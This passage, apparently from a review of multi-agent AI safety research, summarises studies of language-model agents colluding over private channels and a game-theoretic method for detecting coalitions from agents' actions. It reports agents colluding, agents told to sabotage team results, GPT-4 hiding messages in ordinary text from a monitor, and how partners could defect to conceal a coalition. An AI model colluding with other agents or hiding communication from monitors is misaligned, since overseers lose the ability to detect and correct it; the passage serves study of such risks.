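Collusion can also occur in a team whose members all have the same official goal. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that assigned software tasks, scheduled meetings or moved patients between hospitals. The agents discussed their plans before acting, and the team's reward was the sum of its members' rewards. The researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel.

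The researchers measured each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own action while the others kept theirs. A pair's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the pair's average regret. For example, if the members of the pair could each have earned 1 more and the outsiders 3 more, the pair's advantage is 2. Another language model read the conversations and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

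| Change compared with a public channel only | Private channel, ordinary instructions | Private channel, told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without a prompt. The counts in the first column are weak evidence for this. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 11 or more of 19 models about a third of the time. In one message from this condition, an agent only suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of extra communication from that of secrecy. The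 results for agents with a goal of their own are much clearer.

In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups of department agents. When Nakamura and colleagues told such groups to damage the team's results even at their own expense, the team's regret rose from at most 0.09 to between 0.16 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. In other tests, some agents planned in their messages to collude but then chose harmless actions. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

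### Detecting coalitions from their actions

Monitoring agents' messages may fail to reveal coalitions if the agents hide what they mean. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed secret messages in ordinary-looking text, undetected by an equally capable model 26% of the time. An alternative is to infer coalitions from what agents do.

*Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (Xu, Ling and Fang, 2023) uses the prisoner's dilemma to test whether two agents belong to the same coalition. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Agents in different coalitions both defect. Members of a coalition that maximises its total payoff both cooperate, because their total is then 6, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An observer can therefore propose that both defect and see whether they depart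 from the proposal.

Testing every pair of 100 agents would take 4,950 games. Xu and colleagues need fewer because they have one agent play many others at once and add up the payoffs. If nobody departs from the proposal, none of the others belongs to that agent's coalition. Otherwise, the observer tests half of the others and keeps halving the remaining candidates until one partner is left. This method finds the coalition structure of n agents in at most n log₂ n + 3n games, or about 964 for 100 agents. They also proved that no method that learns one yes-or-no answer per game can do much better when there are many agents.

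An observer can rarely make real companies play a prisoner's dilemma, so Xu and colleagues adapted the method to auctions in which the auctioneer sets a separate minimum price for each bidder. The auction version takes about four times as many rounds for large groups. Their methods assume that coalition members fully share their payoffs and don't try to avoid detection. In the prisoner's dilemma, two partners could hide their coalition by defecting. This would reduce their payoff by 4 per test, but it might be worthwhile if their cartel earns much more.

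A language model that tends to cooperate with strangers would look like a member of a coalition. The test could also miss sellers that keep prices high without sharing their profits, because each would still defect in a single prisoner's dilemma and the observer would classify them as separate agents.
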